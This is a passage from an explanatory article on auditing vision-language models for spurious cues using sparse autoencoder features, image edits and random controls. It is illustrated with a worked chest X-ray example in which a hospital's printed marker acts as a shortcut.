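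The random controls must also account for the number of features the auditor searched. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that thousands of candidates will produce many apparent correlations by chance. If each of 49,152 irrelevant features has a 1% chance of seeming related to a hospital, about 490 of them will. The simplest remedy is to choose features using one set of images and test them on another.

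Doing a rough search first makes it easier to choose what to edit at step 4. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) removes one token at a time and checks whether the important ones lie outside the object. It applies this method to images of breast masses.

For step 6, the auditor can rank images by a suspected cue instead of by the feature. *SpurLens* (2025) does this with an object detector and compares a VLM's performance on images with and without the cue. Across 20 pairs of objects and cues, the performance differences correlated at 0.988 with those based on human labels. These comparisons can't separate the cue's effect from that of whatever else accompanies it, so the auditor still needs edits to establish a cause.

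### A hospital marker in the corner

Suppose a chat-style VLM is asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A critic claims that its answer depends on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner, rather than on the lung. The developer replies with a clean map of feature A, which is active over the lower lung. The critic points to a map of feature B, which is active on the black background beside the shoulder. Both maps are misleading in this example.

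The critic claims that the marker affects the answer and that the lung doesn't. The auditor tests both claims by measuring the log-odds of "yes", which are positive when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". If the first claim is true, painting out the marker should lower the log-odds more than painting out an equally large piece of background. If the second is true, replacing the diseased area with healthy lung should leave them unchanged.

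The SAE and the projector take the same patch tokens as input, so both features could affect the answer. When the auditor shifts the crop by one patch, feature A stays active over the same part of the lung, on tokens with ordinary norms. Feature B moves to another part of the background, on tokens with very large norms. Feature B therefore probably follows outlier tokens, and its location is not evidence that the model uses the background.

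Given the random controls, the developer's clean map is almost no evidence that the encoder learned to recognise lungs, let alone pneumonia. Lungs appear in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a feature can match their outline without recognising them. A's IoU is 0.42 with the patient's own lungs and 0.40 with outlines from other patients. A feature from an SAE trained only on the patches' pixels scores 0.38.

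The auditor then edits the X-ray and runs the model again:

| Edit | Feature A | Feature B | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Paint out the marker | 1 | 6 | −0.4 |
| Replace the diseased area with healthy lung | 7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Paint out an equal area of background | 8 | 6 | 1.9 |

Feature A is active on the lung but depends mostly on the marker, while Feature B is active on the background but depends on the diseased lung. The developer's map therefore hid a real shortcut, the marker, and the critic's map suggested one that didn't exist. The critic was still right that the marker affects the answer, but wrong that the lung doesn't, since replacing the diseased area lowered the score by 0.6. The auditor should repeat the edits on many X-rays, using more than one kind of fill, and also paste the marker onto X-rays from other hospitals.

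Removing feature A inside the model lowered the score by 1.6, and removing B lowered it by 0.5. Removing any one of 50 matched features lowered it by at most 0.3, so the answer depends more on A and on B than on comparable features. Painting out the marker lowered the score by 2.4, so some of its effect probably reaches the answer through features other than A, although such effects need not add up exactly. The image edits would have shown that the model uses the marker even if removing A had changed nothing, but removing A helps show how the marker affects the answer.

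The 20 images that activate feature A most strongly all come from the hospital with the marker, so the auditor also looks at images where A is weakly active. Some come from other hospitals and carry the word "PORTABLE", which technicians print on scans made at the bedside. Pasting that word onto other X-rays also raises the score. Feature A therefore seems to respond to printed text in general, and removing one hospital's marker from the training data wouldn't fix the fault. The sparse feature helps most here, because it led the auditor to a cue nobody had suspected.

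### Cues that no heatmap reveals

Suppose the developer retrains the model and trains a new SAE, and none of the new SAE's features is active on the marker. This doesn't show that the model has stopped using the marker, because the SAE may not have a feature for it. If the marker covers 2 of 576 patches and appears on 5% of X-rays, it affects only one patch in 5,760. An SAE can reconstruct those patches poorly with almost no effect on its training score, and the model can still use the information the SAE missed.

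Zhou's distance result shows this problem in practice, since the probe could read the distance but no single sparse feature tracked it well. In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, most types of SAE also missed nearly all the rare directions. The risk may be greater when the SAE's training images differ from the audited images. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that SAEs have helped detect simple spurious features in some settings, but often return null results on unfamiliar data. A larger dictionary or a second SAE may find more cues, but neither guarantees a complete list.

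Some cues also have no particular location. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of images in one class, and the saliency methods couldn't reliably reveal that a network relied on the blur. They also cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A feature for a scanner's contrast or noise might be active across the whole X-ray, so its map would give a viewer little reason to suspect a shortcut.

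An auditor can find an upper limit on how often a specific cue changes a model's answers by testing that cue directly. If pasting a marker onto 300 randomly chosen X-rays changes none of the answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed answers is below about 1%. That limit applies to this marker on similar X-rays, not to untested cues.
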